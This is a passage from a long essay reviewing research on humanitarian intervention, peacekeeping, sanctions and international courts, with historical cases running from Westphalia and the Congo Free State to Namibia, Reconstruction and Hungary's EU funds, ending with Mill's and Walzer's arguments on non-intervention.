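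Other abuses may increase even when the killing does not. *The Case Against Intervention* (Chenoweth, 2012) reported research by the political scientist Dursun Peksen. His results depend heavily on whose side the interveners took, although the headline suggests a general verdict. Using a method that models the decision to intervene together with its consequences, Peksen found that troops who supported the government or stayed neutral made extrajudicial killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment more likely. Troops who opposed the government made only political imprisonment more likely. It made little difference whether the intervener was a liberal democracy or an international organisation.

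These results are awkward for the law on intervention, which is most permissive about troops whom a government has invited.

### Peacekeepers

UN peacekeepers usually arrive with the host government's consent, and researchers have studied them more than any other kind of intervener. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared monthly UN personnel numbers with monthly civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Fewer civilians died where the UN deployed more soldiers and police, and far fewer died where it deployed several thousand troops and several hundred police. The force that the Security Council left in Rwanda during the genocide was much smaller than that.

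The political scientist Matthew Kocher published a critical re-analysis of this study in 2014, and Hultman and colleagues defended their results the next year. They also had to explain why massacres continued in countries with peacekeepers. In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, they argued that the violence in South Sudan might have been even worse without the UN. That may well be true, but anyone could defend any failed mission the same way, so the argument needs support from a better comparison.

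Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek used the rotation of African states through the Security Council to study whether peacekeepers protect civilians. States with more influence on the Council get more peacekeepers sent to the conflicts they care about. The rotation does not depend on how many civilians are dying in a particular war, so it changes the number of peacekeepers for reasons largely unrelated to the violence. They found that the additional peacekeepers protected civilians. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of wars with more and fewer peacekeepers, but it assumes that a country's turn on the Council affects the war only through peacekeeping. A Council member might also bring diplomatic pressure or aid.

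By 2020 the evidence was good enough that Walter, Howard and Fortna, in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, proposed that researchers stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why. They still saw important limitations in the statistical work. Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson found that a local UN presence protected civilians against rebels, but that peacekeepers struggled to stop government forces. This is the most important limitation for people attacked by their own rulers. A mission that fights the host government's army risks losing that government's permission to stay. UN troops do seem to limit killing by governments more effectively when a separate regional or international force works alongside them.

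Zeng's newer results are less encouraging about the long run. She divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and followed them from 1994 to 2020. After peacekeepers arrived in a square, the yearly chance of deadly conflict fell by about 10 percentage points at first and 20 points ten years later. The average chance in those squares was only 19 percent, so a 20-point fall makes sense only if conflict would otherwise have become more common. This is hard to check, especially because conflict was already increasing before the peacekeepers came.

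Zeng estimates that deaths were about 14.6 percent lower in the first year, but the margin of error includes no effect. Eight to ten years after deployment, deaths were significantly higher. Many missions had left by then (the average stay in squares with a single deployment was 5.9 years), and others stayed but were too weak to end the war. Zeng also found that the UN's 2013 offensive against armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reduced violence not aimed at civilians but did little to protect civilians.

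A government can expel the peacekeepers who protect its people, as happened in Mali. The political scientist William Nomikos compared Malian villages near the border with Burkina Faso, where the UN patrolled, with similar villages across the border, where it did not. The patrols made violence between communities less likely. In 2023, Mali's military rulers forced the UN out by withdrawing their consent to the mission, and relied on Russian mercenaries instead. In Good Authority's *Mali's post-U.N. experiment has failed* (2026), Nomikos attributes nearly 1,500 civilian deaths between December 2023 and June 2025 to joint operations by the army and the Russians, about four times as many as he attributes to the main jihadist group. The peacekeepers' departure may not have caused all of the increase in deaths, because a government that planned a more brutal war had good reason to remove witnesses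 first.

### Can the hope of rescue cause a massacre?

Alan Kuperman, who also questioned the case for war in Libya, argues that the prospect of outside intervention can start the killing. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency of people to take bigger risks when they are insured, such as parking a car on a street where theft is common. Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* argues that the emerging norm of rescue works like a bad insurance policy, because it encourages weak groups to rebel but usually brings help too late to protect their civilians from retaliation.

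Kuperman's argument depends on the claim that most mass killing follows a rebellion. He cites an older study by Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr, who counted 44 genocides and politicides between 1943 and 1988. By his reading, the victim group had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of them, though another scholar, Jon Western, disputes this. If a government is likely to answer rebellion with massacre, a weak minority has a strong reason to keep the peace. The hope of foreign help can remove that reason. Some minority leaders may become reckless, and others may attack policemen to provoke the government into retaliating against civilians in front of foreign cameras.

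Kuperman concludes that the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) revolted because it expected NATO to win the war for it, and he tried to rule out other explanations. Kosovo's Albanians had endured Serbian oppression for most of a decade without armed revolt. The KLA's leaders did not underestimate Serbian reprisals. One of them, Hashim Thaçi, admitted that "we were endangering civilian lives, too, a great number of lives". Restraint had kept most Albanians alive, so the leaders did not think large numbers would die whatever they did. They also had no hope of beating the Serbian forces alone. An Albanian negotiator, Dugi Gorani, said that as more civilians were killed, "the chances of international intervention became bigger".

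Western threats also helped the rebels directly. In October 1998 the threat of bombing made Milošević pull back troops, and the KLA used the ceasefire to retake territory and renew its attacks. Kuperman believes that without such threats Serbia might have put down the revolt with a few hundred deaths instead of thousands.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews KLA leaders gave after they had won, when they had reason to present a desperate gamble as a plan. But a press report from 1993 had already described Kosovo Albanians as counting on foreign military intervention, so the leaders did not invent the whole story afterwards. The estimate of a few hundred deaths is weaker, because it assumes that Milošević would have stopped there and that the Albanians would have accepted defeat.

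Western governments also erred in Kosovo by paying little attention to the Albanians while they were peaceful and leaving them out of the 1995 settlement for Bosnia. The Kosovo journalist Veton Surroi warned in 1996 that this taught people to distrust peaceful methods. Kuperman himself thinks the United States should have joined European efforts in 1997 to offer Serbia incentives to restore Kosovo's autonomy. Outsiders can reduce moral hazard by rewarding peaceful movements as well as by refusing to help violent ones.

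### A threat that only one side believes

*The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine the dispute between Kuperman's side and those who think the threat of intervention deters killers. A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how both sides can be right.

Suppose a government and a minority divide land and power worth 100 points. In peacetime the government has 80 and the minority has 20. If they go to war, each side loses 15 points and the winner takes all 100. The minority has a 30 percent chance of winning, but if the government massacres minority civilians, that chance falls to 10 percent and the minority loses another 10 points. Outsiders intervene only if there is a massacre.

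| If there is a massacre, outsiders might... | Minority expects from rebelling | Government expects from war with a massacre | Government expects from war without one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | −15 | 75 | 55 | Peace |
| give the minority victory (minority expects a 50% chance of this, government 10%) | 30 | 66 | 55 | Rebellion and massacre |
| give the minority victory (both expect 50%) | 15 | 30 | 55 | Peace |
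| restore the old 20–80 division (both expect 50%) | −10 | 70 | 55 | Peace |
| restore it and impose a 50-point penalty on the government's leaders (both expect 50%) | 15 | 45 | 55 | Peace |

The minority rebels only if it expects more than the 20 points it already has. In the second row, it expects a 50% chance of 100 points and a 50% chance of 10, for an average of 55. Subtracting 15 for the war and 10 for the massacre leaves 30, so it rebels. The government thinks rescue is unlikely and goes ahead with the massacre. But if the government thought rescue was as likely as the minority did, as in the third row, it would fight without a massacre. The minority would then expect no rescue and would not rebel.

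Kuperman's account depends on this difference in beliefs, which he explains in several ways. For example, each side may believe what suits it, or a government may accept the risk of intervention because it wants to frighten other minorities.

Restoring the old division removes the minority's incentive to rebel, even if the two sides disagree about how likely intervention is. But it gives the government little to fear, so if a war began for some other reason, the government would still gain from massacre. Threatening its leaders with a personal penalty, such as prison or the loss of their fortunes, removes the incentive to massacre if they believe the threat. Kydd and Straus similarly find, using their own model, that intervention has fewer of the bad effects its critics fear if it is relatively neutral and decision-makers face other penalties for atrocities.

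It's hard to stop a massacre without helping one side. NATO could not have protected Kosovo's Albanians from Serbian forces without weakening those forces, and if Krain is right, impartial troops do little once a genocide has begun. A policy that discourages rebellion may therefore be bad at stopping a massacre once people have rebelled anyway.

Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied to Kuperman that civil wars and mass killings became less common after the early 1990s even as humanitarian interventions became more common. If the hope of rescue were a major cause of rebellion, we would expect civil wars to have increased. The trend cannot rule out a smaller effect, because the end of the Cold War changed many other things. Defenders of intervention cannot credit it for the trend either. The World Peace Foundation's *The Pistol on the Wall* notes that atrocities were already declining before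 governments adopted an agenda for preventing them.

Kuperman's own figures suggest that the hope of rescue is often a weak temptation to rebel. In 1995, after the United States had protected Iraq's Kurds and while the UN and NATO were in Bosnia, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were engaged in substantial armed rebellion. He also accepts that intervention has saved thousands of lives and may have deterred some killing. There is also a moral objection to refusing to rescue civilians from massacre in order to discourage other rebels, since it makes those civilians suffer for a decision in which they usually had no say.

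### Sanctions, publicity and courts

Sanctions are meant to put pressure on a government without killing anyone. In *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* (2008), Reed Wood studied sanctions and repression from 1976 to 2001 and found that sanctioned governments became more repressive. He argues that sanctions threaten rulers' hold on power, so they protect their core supporters and crack down on potential challengers. This resembles the later finding about losing armies. It is hard to prove that sanctions cause the repression, because governments often impose them on regimes that are already getting worse.

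Conley-Zilkic and colleagues reviewed research on a range of such measures and found that sanctions have a fairly poor record of compelling change. They work best when an ally or an international organisation imposes them and asks for something modest. Broad sanctions seem to have more effect than sanctions on particular people or firms, but they also do more harm to the civilians they are supposed to help. Outsiders of every kind have more influence over perpetrators who are their allies. The governments best placed to restrain a perpetrator are therefore often the ones protecting it, as the United States did in 1971 and China did over the Rohingya.

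Publicity is a less demanding form of outside action. In *J'Accuse!*, Krain (2012) examined genocides and politicides between 1976 and 2008 and found that the killing became less severe after criticism by Amnesty International, the Western press or the UN Commission on Human Rights. Perpetrators may reduce the killing to recover their reputation or escape further pressure. Conley-Zilkic and colleagues agree that naming perpetrators can reduce the scale of the violence, but doubt that any diplomacy will make a government abandon mass killing once it is well under way.

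The International Criminal Court can impose a version of the personal penalty in the last row of the table. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons compared countries that had experienced civil wars. They found that the court deters some governments, as well as rebel groups that want to be seen as legitimate. A government that joins the court may already have decided to behave better, which would make the court look more influential than it is, although Jo and Simmons tried to account for this.

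Kuperman is sceptical for two other reasons. A ruler who thinks he is about to lose power, and perhaps his life, will not worry much about a distant trial. And once prosecutors have indicted him, mediators can no longer offer him an amnesty in exchange for stopping. Conley-Zilkic and colleagues think the evidence is too limited to say whether international prosecutions deter atrocities.

Human rights treaties have even less force behind them. The American lawyer Oona Hathaway found in 2002 that governments that ratified them often behaved no better than those that didn't, and sometimes worse. Simmons later argued that treaties help most in countries moving towards democracy, where citizens can use them in court or organise around them. In a stable dictatorship, judges and activists have little freedom to do either. The political scientist Christopher Fariss found that changes in monitoring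 had also distorted the earlier results. Monitors have become better at finding abuses and stricter about what counts as one, so a government looks worse over time even if its conduct has not changed. After he corrected for this, countries that had ratified the torture convention tended to respect human rights more, though this doesn't show that the treaty was the cause.

### Britain and the slave trade

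Britain's effort to end the Atlantic slave trade may be the longest and most expensive humanitarian campaign by a single government. Parliament banned British participation in 1807, and the Royal Navy began patrolling the West African coast the next year. Over the following half-century it seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people.

Britain had no general right to stop other countries' ships in peacetime. It paid Spain and Portugal to accept restrictions on the slave trade, and it pressed many governments to sign treaties that let the navy search their vessels. When bargaining failed, it used force. In 1845 Parliament authorised the seizure of Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's agreement, and in 1850 British warships went after them inside Brazilian harbours. Brazil passed an effective ban that September. The number of enslaved Africans arriving there fell from more than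 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Brazil had its own opponents of the trade, but it probably would not have acted so suddenly without the warships.

Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and that it cost Britain an average of nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Most of that cost came from the effects on Britain's sugar colonies rather than from naval spending, because the colonies could no longer import slaves while their competitors in Cuba and Brazil could. The total therefore depends on guesses about how the colonies would otherwise have fared. Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain persisted mainly because its governments often needed the votes of a religious minority that regarded slavery as a sin.

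The campaign succeeded slowly. Roughly a quarter of all enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic left after 1807, and the trade to Cuba lasted until the 1860s. The navy could catch slavers because their victims had to cross an ocean, but it had no comparable way to help people already enslaved on plantations in Brazil, where slavery remained legal until 1888. Britain also used the campaign to extend its power. It bombarded Lagos in 1851, citing the slave trade, and annexed the city ten years later.

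### Where the evidence is strongest

Consensual peacekeeping with large numbers of troops has the best evidence. Several research teams using different methods have found that it reduces civilian deaths while the troops are present. But this evidence is mostly about ordinary civil wars. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Peace Operations* reviews 129 reports, only nine of which deal with mass atrocities as such, and describes the findings on prevention as mixed. It draws firmer conclusions about what distinguishes successful missions, including many troops, strong commitment and early deployment.

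Force against the perpetrators probably has the best chance of quickly stopping a genocide in progress. The evidence is limited because outsiders have seldom tried it, and the clearest successes were invasions by neighbours with their own reasons to win. Arming or supporting rebels without ensuring their victory is much riskier for civilians. Some statistical evidence supports public criticism, which takes few resources. Some evidence also suggests that prosecution helps, but it is disputed. There is more evidence against broad sanctions as a way to protect people than for them.

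*Distilling the Atrocity Prevention Literature*, by Daniel Solomon, a researcher at the museum, describes a wider review of nearly 400 reports on twelve kinds of action. Strong commitment, international coordination and combining several measures were each associated with success in more than one kind of action. The review found very little research on what makes sanctions, public criticism or support for rebels effective. Research was especially scarce on whether it matters if the killers are a government or an armed group.

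## What happened when territory was granted on humane conditions?

Peacekeepers, sanctions and prosecutors usually come after a ruler has control. Governments have sometimes acted earlier, by demanding promises to treat the inhabitants humanely in return for land, recognition or membership in an international organization. Anyone handing out shares of the future could demand similar promises, so it matters whether rulers kept such promises in the past and who enforced them.

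| Grant | Main promise | Monitor | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German princes' authority over religion, 1648 | Tolerate established minority worship | Imperial courts and assembly, with France and Sweden as guarantors | Action by other princes or the guarantors |
| Congo Free State, 1885 | Protect the inhabitants and allow free trade | None in practice | None |
| New and enlarged European states, from 1919 | Equal rights and schools for minorities | League of Nations | Left to the League's Council |
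| South West Africa, 1920 | Promote the inhabitants' wellbeing | League of Nations, later the UN | None specified |
| Defeated southern states of the US, 1868–70 | Let Black men vote | Congress, federal courts and the army | Loss of seats in Congress, prosecution |
| European Union membership, since 1993 | Democracy, the rule of law, minority rights | European Commission and the EU's court | Before entry, delay; afterwards, fines and loss of money or votes |

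### Worship in the Holy Roman Empire

Under the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, a German prince still chose his territory's official religion but had less power over people who rejected it. Protestants under a Catholic ruler could keep worshipping if they had done so in 1624, the benchmark year the negotiators chose. The online collection German History in Documents and Images notes that the treaty also used 1 January 1624 to settle claims to land and income. According to the Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017), religious minorities could also worship at home, raise their children in their own faith, and emigrate. German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)* explains that the Augsburg settlement had already let people emigrate if they paid a departure tax, but that serfs gained this right only in 1648.

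The benchmark gave judges a question of fact to decide instead of one about theology. Rulers of the same faith in other territories could also retaliate on a minority's behalf. In 1719 the Catholic ruler of the Palatinate banned the Calvinist catechism and seized the Calvinists' part of a shared church in Heidelberg. Prussia and Hanover closed Catholic churches in their own lands, and he returned the Calvinists' part the next year. The retaliation worked, though it punished Catholics who had done nothing wrong.

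The 1648 settlement had limits. The emperor had exempted most of his Austrian and Bohemian lands. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants to leave, giving those without property eight days. The treaty allowed emigrants at least three years, but he called them rebels and claimed it did not apply. Prussia took in most of them and did not go to war over the expulsion. Even so, Germany had no second religious war like the one that ended in 1648, and the settlement lasted until the Empire dissolved in 1806. According to a history published by LWL, a regional authority in Westphalia, the settlement shaped German statehood for longer than any constitution since.

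### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony, but his government did not. From 1879 his agent, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, persuaded chiefs along the Congo River to sign away land and authority to an association that Leopold controlled. Leopold presented the association as a charitable venture that would open central Africa to commerce and end the slave trade there. The United States recognised the association's flag as that of a friendly government in April 1884, and Germany did the same in November.

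Most other powers followed during a conference in Berlin that ended in February 1885. Fourteen states took part, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, but no ruler from the Congo did. Belgium's parliament then allowed Leopold, who never went to the Congo, to become sovereign of the new Congo Free State on the understanding that it was his alone.

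The conditions were in the conference's final treaty, the General Act, which Leopold's association accepted. As extracted in *The Berlin Conference (1885)*, Article V forbids trade monopolies, and Article VI binds the powers "to watch over the preservation of the native tribes". The Act also committed them to help suppress slavery. It provided for an international commission to oversee navigation, with some supervisory duties, but governments never set it up. They had come to Berlin mainly to secure free trade and shipping, and they specified no penalty for mistreating Africans.

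Leopold got around the ban on monopolies by claiming to be an owner rather than a trader. A decree of 1885 gave the state all "vacant" land, which officials took to include the forests where villagers hunted and gathered. In 1891 he began reserving the ivory and wild rubber on this land for the state. His defenders said a landowner who collected his own produce was not monopolising trade. The holder of a star system would have an even better claim to own everything in it, so a promise about trade or fair dealing might mean very little there.

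Rubber made the Congo profitable in the 1890s, when bicycle and car makers needed tyres. Officials and private companies, some half-owned by the state, set quotas for each village. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, and they burned villages and shot people who resisted. Officers wanted proof that soldiers had not wasted cartridges on hunting, so soldiers brought back severed hands, sometimes cut from living people. Many officials earned larger bonuses for collecting more rubber.

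Missionaries had been reporting abuses for years when E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the Africans. In 1903 the House of Commons asked the British government to consult the other signatories of the Berlin Act, who showed little interest. Several of them used forced labour in their own colonies, and France had granted concessions in its neighbouring colony to companies that used similar methods.

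Britain also sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river. Refugees told him that life at home "had become intolerable" and that they faced death for failing to deliver enough rubber. In his account, extracted in *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement*, the population of the Lukolela district fell from 5,000 when he visited in 1887 to fewer than 600 in 1903. People there blamed sleeping sickness and lack of food as well as the demands of officials.

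There is no reliable figure for the Congo's population loss because the country had no proper census until the 1920s. Adam Hochschild's popular history *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) put the fall at about 10 million, or half the population, between 1880 and 1920. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson later estimated a decline of between one and five million. Both estimates include losses from disease, hunger, flight and fewer births, so neither counts only murders. But forced labour made the hunger and disease worse, since men who spent weeks gathering rubber could not clear fields or hunt.

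After Britain published Casement's report in 1904, Leopold reluctantly appointed a commission of enquiry, which he probably expected to clear him. Its three members heard hundreds of witnesses and confirmed most of the accusations the next year. The Baptist Missionary Society published an English abstract of their findings, Macalpine's *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry*. Belgium annexed the Congo in November 1908, took over its debts and agreed to pay Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices.

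Leopold's state won recognition within a few months, but ending his rule took more than twenty years. The Berlin Act helped his critics because it let Britain argue that the Congo was an international matter, but it obliged nobody to act. Britain had more influence after Belgium annexed the Congo and wanted recognition for its new colony. Campaigners such as the novelist Arthur Conan Doyle, who published *The Crime of the Congo* (1909), kept up the pressure. Britain withheld recognition until 1913, by which time Belgium had opened the country to trade and largely ended the rubber system, though Belgian officials continued to use forced labour for other purposes.

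### Minorities and the League of Nations

The peace settlement after the First World War left some 25 to 30 million people as minorities in new or enlarged states in eastern Europe. In return for recognition and territory, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Yugoslavia and Greece signed treaties with the victors promising minorities equality before the law, religious freedom and, where they were numerous, primary schooling in their own language. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, guaranteed these promises.

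Anyone could send the League a petition about a breach. Officials checked it against rules such as a ban on violent language and asked the accused government to comment. A committee, usually of three members of the League's Council, then considered it. Only a Council member could put the complaint before the full Council, and few did. Petitioners had no right to a hearing, and most cases the League pursued ended in private bargaining with the government. When Poland evicted German settlers from their farms, the League's court advised in 1923 that the evictions broke the treaty. Most of the settlers had already gone, but Poland later paid compensation.

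Poland resented rules that did not bind the great powers. Germany had signed no general minority treaty, yet it could denounce Poland's treatment of Germans. In September 1934 Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League's Assembly that Poland would stop cooperating with the monitoring until the same system applied to every state. Britain, France and Italy replied that a state could not release itself from a treaty, and did nothing more.

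A separate agreement on Upper Silesia, a region split between Germany and Poland in 1922, worked much better for a time. For fifteen years it let individuals on either side petition the Council directly. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish man whose employer in German Upper Silesia had dismissed him, complained to the Council about the new Nazi anti-Jewish laws. Germany blamed mistakes by junior officials and suspended the laws in the region. It probably complied because it wanted Poland to keep protecting Germans across the border. This resembles what happened in Heidelberg in 1720. When the agreement expired in July 1937, the Nazi government applied the laws there.

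### South West Africa

The victors also took Germany's colonies and placed them under mandates, whose administrators were answerable to the League. South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, where German forces had killed most of the Herero people and about half of the Nama between 1904 and 1908. South Africa could govern the territory as part of its own, but it had to promote the inhabitants' "material and moral well-being" and report to the League every year.

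The Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts, read the reports but could not inspect the territory, and inhabitants had to send their petitions through the South African authorities. In 1922 South African forces, using aircraft, killed about a hundred people in an operation against the Bondelswarts, a Nama community that had resisted a tax on dogs. The commission criticised the operation, but South Africa faced no penalty.

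When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa asked the United Nations for permission to annex the territory, and the General Assembly refused. South Africa then stopped sending reports and extended apartheid there. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate still applied and that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone. Ethiopia and Liberia sued over apartheid in 1960. After six years the judges split seven to seven, and their president's casting vote decided that the two countries had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The inhabitants could not sue either, so no one could enforce the promise about their treatment in court.

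The General Assembly responded by ending the mandate in 1966. In 1971 the court advised that South Africa was occupying the territory illegally and must leave, but South Africa stayed for nearly two more decades. Britain, France and the United States vetoed mandatory economic sanctions over Namibia. South Africa agreed to leave in 1988, after a long guerrilla war and heavy fighting against Cuban and Angolan troops in Angola. The deal also required Cuba to withdraw its troops. Namibia became independent in March 1990.

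The court's opinions helped deny South Africa the title that Leopold had obtained so easily, though they did not drive it out. South Africa therefore bore the burden of holding a country that almost nobody accepted as South African.

### Slave states, free states and the end of Reconstruction

In 1820 the United States divided land that few American settlers had yet reached, giving the Native peoples who lived there no say. Under the Missouri Compromise, Missouri joined the Union as a slave state and Maine as a free one. Congress also banned slavery north of latitude 36°30′ in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase, the region bought from France in 1803. Slave and free states both got room to expand, and the Senate stayed evenly balanced between them.

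The Missouri Compromise is the case here that most resembles dividing the future between people with incompatible values. It did not protect anyone enslaved on the slaveholders' side of the line. The country's enslaved population grew from about 1.5 million in 1820 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Politicians who praised the compromise for keeping the peace meant peace between slaveholders and other free citizens.

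That peace did not last either. The war with Mexico added land that the compromise had not covered, and in 1850 Congress had to bargain again. It admitted California as a free state but passed a much harsher law on escaped slaves, which required federal officials to recover them from free states and let those officials force bystanders to help. Northerners who had been willing to leave slavery alone in the South could now be made to take part in it. In 1854 Congress abandoned the 1820 line and let settlers in Kansas and Nebraska vote on slavery, and armed groups then fought over Kansas. The Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that Congress had never had the power to ban slavery in the territories.

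After the Civil War ended slavery, Congress required most of the defeated southern states to let Black men vote and to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal citizenship, before they could return to Congress. The laws readmitting them generally barred them from ever changing their constitutions to take the vote away from those who now had it.

At first the federal government enforced these terms. Georgia's legislature expelled its Black members within weeks of the state's readmission in 1868, so Congress put Georgia back under military rule until it reinstated them. In 1871 President Grant sent troops into parts of South Carolina and suspended the right to challenge detention in court there, and prosecutors broke up the local Ku Klux Klan. Around 2,000 Black men held public office in the South during these years.

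Northern voters then lost interest, especially after a financial crash in 1873, and the Supreme Court narrowed the government's power to prosecute racist violence. In 1877 President Hayes withdrew the soldiers guarding the last two Republican state governments in the South, which soon fell. Despite the terms of its readmission, Mississippi adopted a constitution in 1890 that used taxes and literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and other states copied it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900.

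The Fourteenth Amendment still gave Congress a remedy, because a state that denies men the vote must lose some of its seats in the House of Representatives. Congress never applied that penalty, and effective federal protection of Black voters returned only in 1965.

### Hungary and the European Union

The European Union's membership conditions concern courts, corruption and discrimination rather than massacre, but they allow a comparison of one organisation's influence before and after it admits a state. In 1993 EU leaders required new members to have stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and protection for minorities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then reported regularly on each candidate. In 1997 it recommended leaving Slovakia out of the first membership talks because of the authoritarian conduct of its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar. He did not reform, but he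 lost power after an election the next year, and under his successors Slovakia caught up quickly enough to join in 2004 alongside Hungary.

The EU cannot expel a country once it has joined. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, governments can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. The European Parliament began this procedure against Hungary in 2018 over Viktor Orbán's weakening of the courts and other checks on his power. The procedure then stalled for years, according to Daily News Hungary. Poland's government, which faced the same procedure, had promised to block any sanction.

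Money was easier to withhold because governments could freeze it by a large majority instead of unanimously. A regulation in force since 2021 lets the EU suspend funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. In December 2022 governments froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches* reports that the Commission kept the measures in place after Orbán's government passed an inadequate law on conflicts of interest in 2024. Hungary permanently lost more than €1 billion of the money when it expired, according to European Newsroom's *Hungary loses right to EU aid worth more than €1 billion*.

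The Commission was less firm with a separate set of frozen funds. On 13 December 2023 it decided that Hungary had done enough on judicial independence to become eligible for about €10.2 billion. EU leaders met the next day to discuss Ukraine, and Euronews (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament suspected the Commission of paying Orbán to drop his veto on helping Ukraine. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, recommended annulling the decision. Her non-binding view, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), was that the Commission had released the money before the reforms were in force. She found insufficient support for the claim that the Commission had misused its powers.

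Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to fight corruption and recover the frozen funds. By October the new government had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, and the EU released €4.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). In November the Commission's preliminary assessment found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 requirements for up to €10 billion more, as The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls* (2026) reported. Magyar has also sought to end the Article 7 procedure, with support from the EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament.

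The freeze did little to change Orbán's conduct in more than three years. It may have helped his opponents by giving voters a reason to replace him, as exclusion from the talks may have done in Slovakia. But nobody can separate its effect from the effect of anger about prices or corruption. It also gave Magyar a strong reason to pass reforms quickly. In both countries, outside pressure depended on an election that the government could lose.

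### Does leverage end with the grant?

Outsiders usually had the most influence over a ruler or state just before they granted what it wanted. Leopold needed recognition in 1884, and Poland wanted secure borders in 1919. Afterwards, enforcing the promises of humane treatment meant a quarrel, an expense or a war for the benefit of people in another country.

But the Åland Islands are a clear exception. In 1921 the League awarded these Swedish-speaking islands to Finland, which promised to protect their language, schools and local landownership. It has kept their autonomy for more than a century, long after the League disappeared. Finland was a democracy with an influential Swedish-speaking minority on the mainland, and it wanted good relations with Sweden. The islanders might have fared well without the promises, so it is hard to say how much the promises achieved.

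Outsiders also kept leverage where the ruler still needed something from them. Hungary wanted its payments, Belgium wanted recognition of its colony, and Germany wanted protection for Germans on the other side of Upper Silesia. Even a landowner as powerful as Leopold had to sell his rubber in Europe. The holder of a distant, self-sufficient share might need nothing from outsiders, who would then have much less influence over it than Britain had over Leopold.

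Releasing a share in stages would preserve some influence, but the grantors would have to remain willing to use it. In the American South, Congress had the troops, the courts and a constitutional penalty, and it still gave up within a decade of readmitting the first states. The people it abandoned could no longer vote in large enough numbers to reverse that.

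## When does a ruler lose the right to be left alone?

In its 1986 Nicaragua ruling, the International Court of Justice held that abuses at home give no foreign state a right to use force. Philosophers can ask whether the law should be that way. Steven Lee points out in *Sovereignty and human rights* that writers in the just war tradition accepted wrongs other than aggression as grounds for war up to the end of the seventeenth century. The modern case for leaving tyrants alone therefore needs an argument, and one of the most influential appeals to liberty rather than law.

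### Mill on freedom from abroad

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill (1859), in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, asked whether a free country should help another people overthrow its own tyrant. He answered that it seldom should, for these reasons:

1. A people stays free only if enough of its members will fight anyone at home who tries to take their freedom away.
2. People learn that willingness mainly by struggling for freedom themselves.
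3. Winning the struggle is also the only good evidence that they have learned it.
4. If foreigners win it for them, a new tyrant will probably soon take over.
5. So foreigners should seldom fight to free a people from its native rulers.

The third step is the weakest. A ruler with tanks and aircraft can defeat people who value freedom as much as anyone does. West Germany and Japan also stayed democratic after foreign armies defeated their old regimes, although both had some earlier experience of elected parliaments. And Mill's argument depends on people learning from the struggle to build free institutions, so it gives no reason to stand by while a ruler massacres them.

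Mill made an exception where foreigners were already keeping the tyrant in power. In 1849 Russia's army helped Austria crush a Hungarian revolt that had seemed likely to win. Mill thought Britain could honourably have threatened to fight on the Hungarian side, though he doubted it could safely have done so alone.

Mill also thought that outsiders who protect a ruler become responsible for how he governs. The British in India had promised to defend local princes against invasion and rebellion. Mill argued that this removed the only things a despot had to fear, and that many princes became either more oppressive or too feeble to keep order. The ruler of Oude (Awadh), a kingdom in northern India, had promised by treaty to reform, and for fifty years Britain complained without acting. Mill held Britain accountable for the misrule of those years and called its takeover in 1856 "a criminally tardy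 discharge of an imperative duty".

Mill's point about protection applies to any settlement that guarantees rulers their territory. Whoever frees a ruler from the fear of revolt and conquest takes on some responsibility for what he does next. But Mill's example shows that such an argument can serve the interests of the person making it. He had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which annexed Oude. He also classed Indians as "barbarians", who in his view had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would prepare them to become one. Oude became a centre of the revolt against the Company in 1857.

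### Walzer's presumption

The American political theorist Michael Walzer rebuilt Mill's argument in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, and applied it to every people instead of only to supposedly civilised ones. Answering his critics three years later, Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, defended a position that goes roughly like this:

1. People have a right to live under institutions that their own community has worked out.
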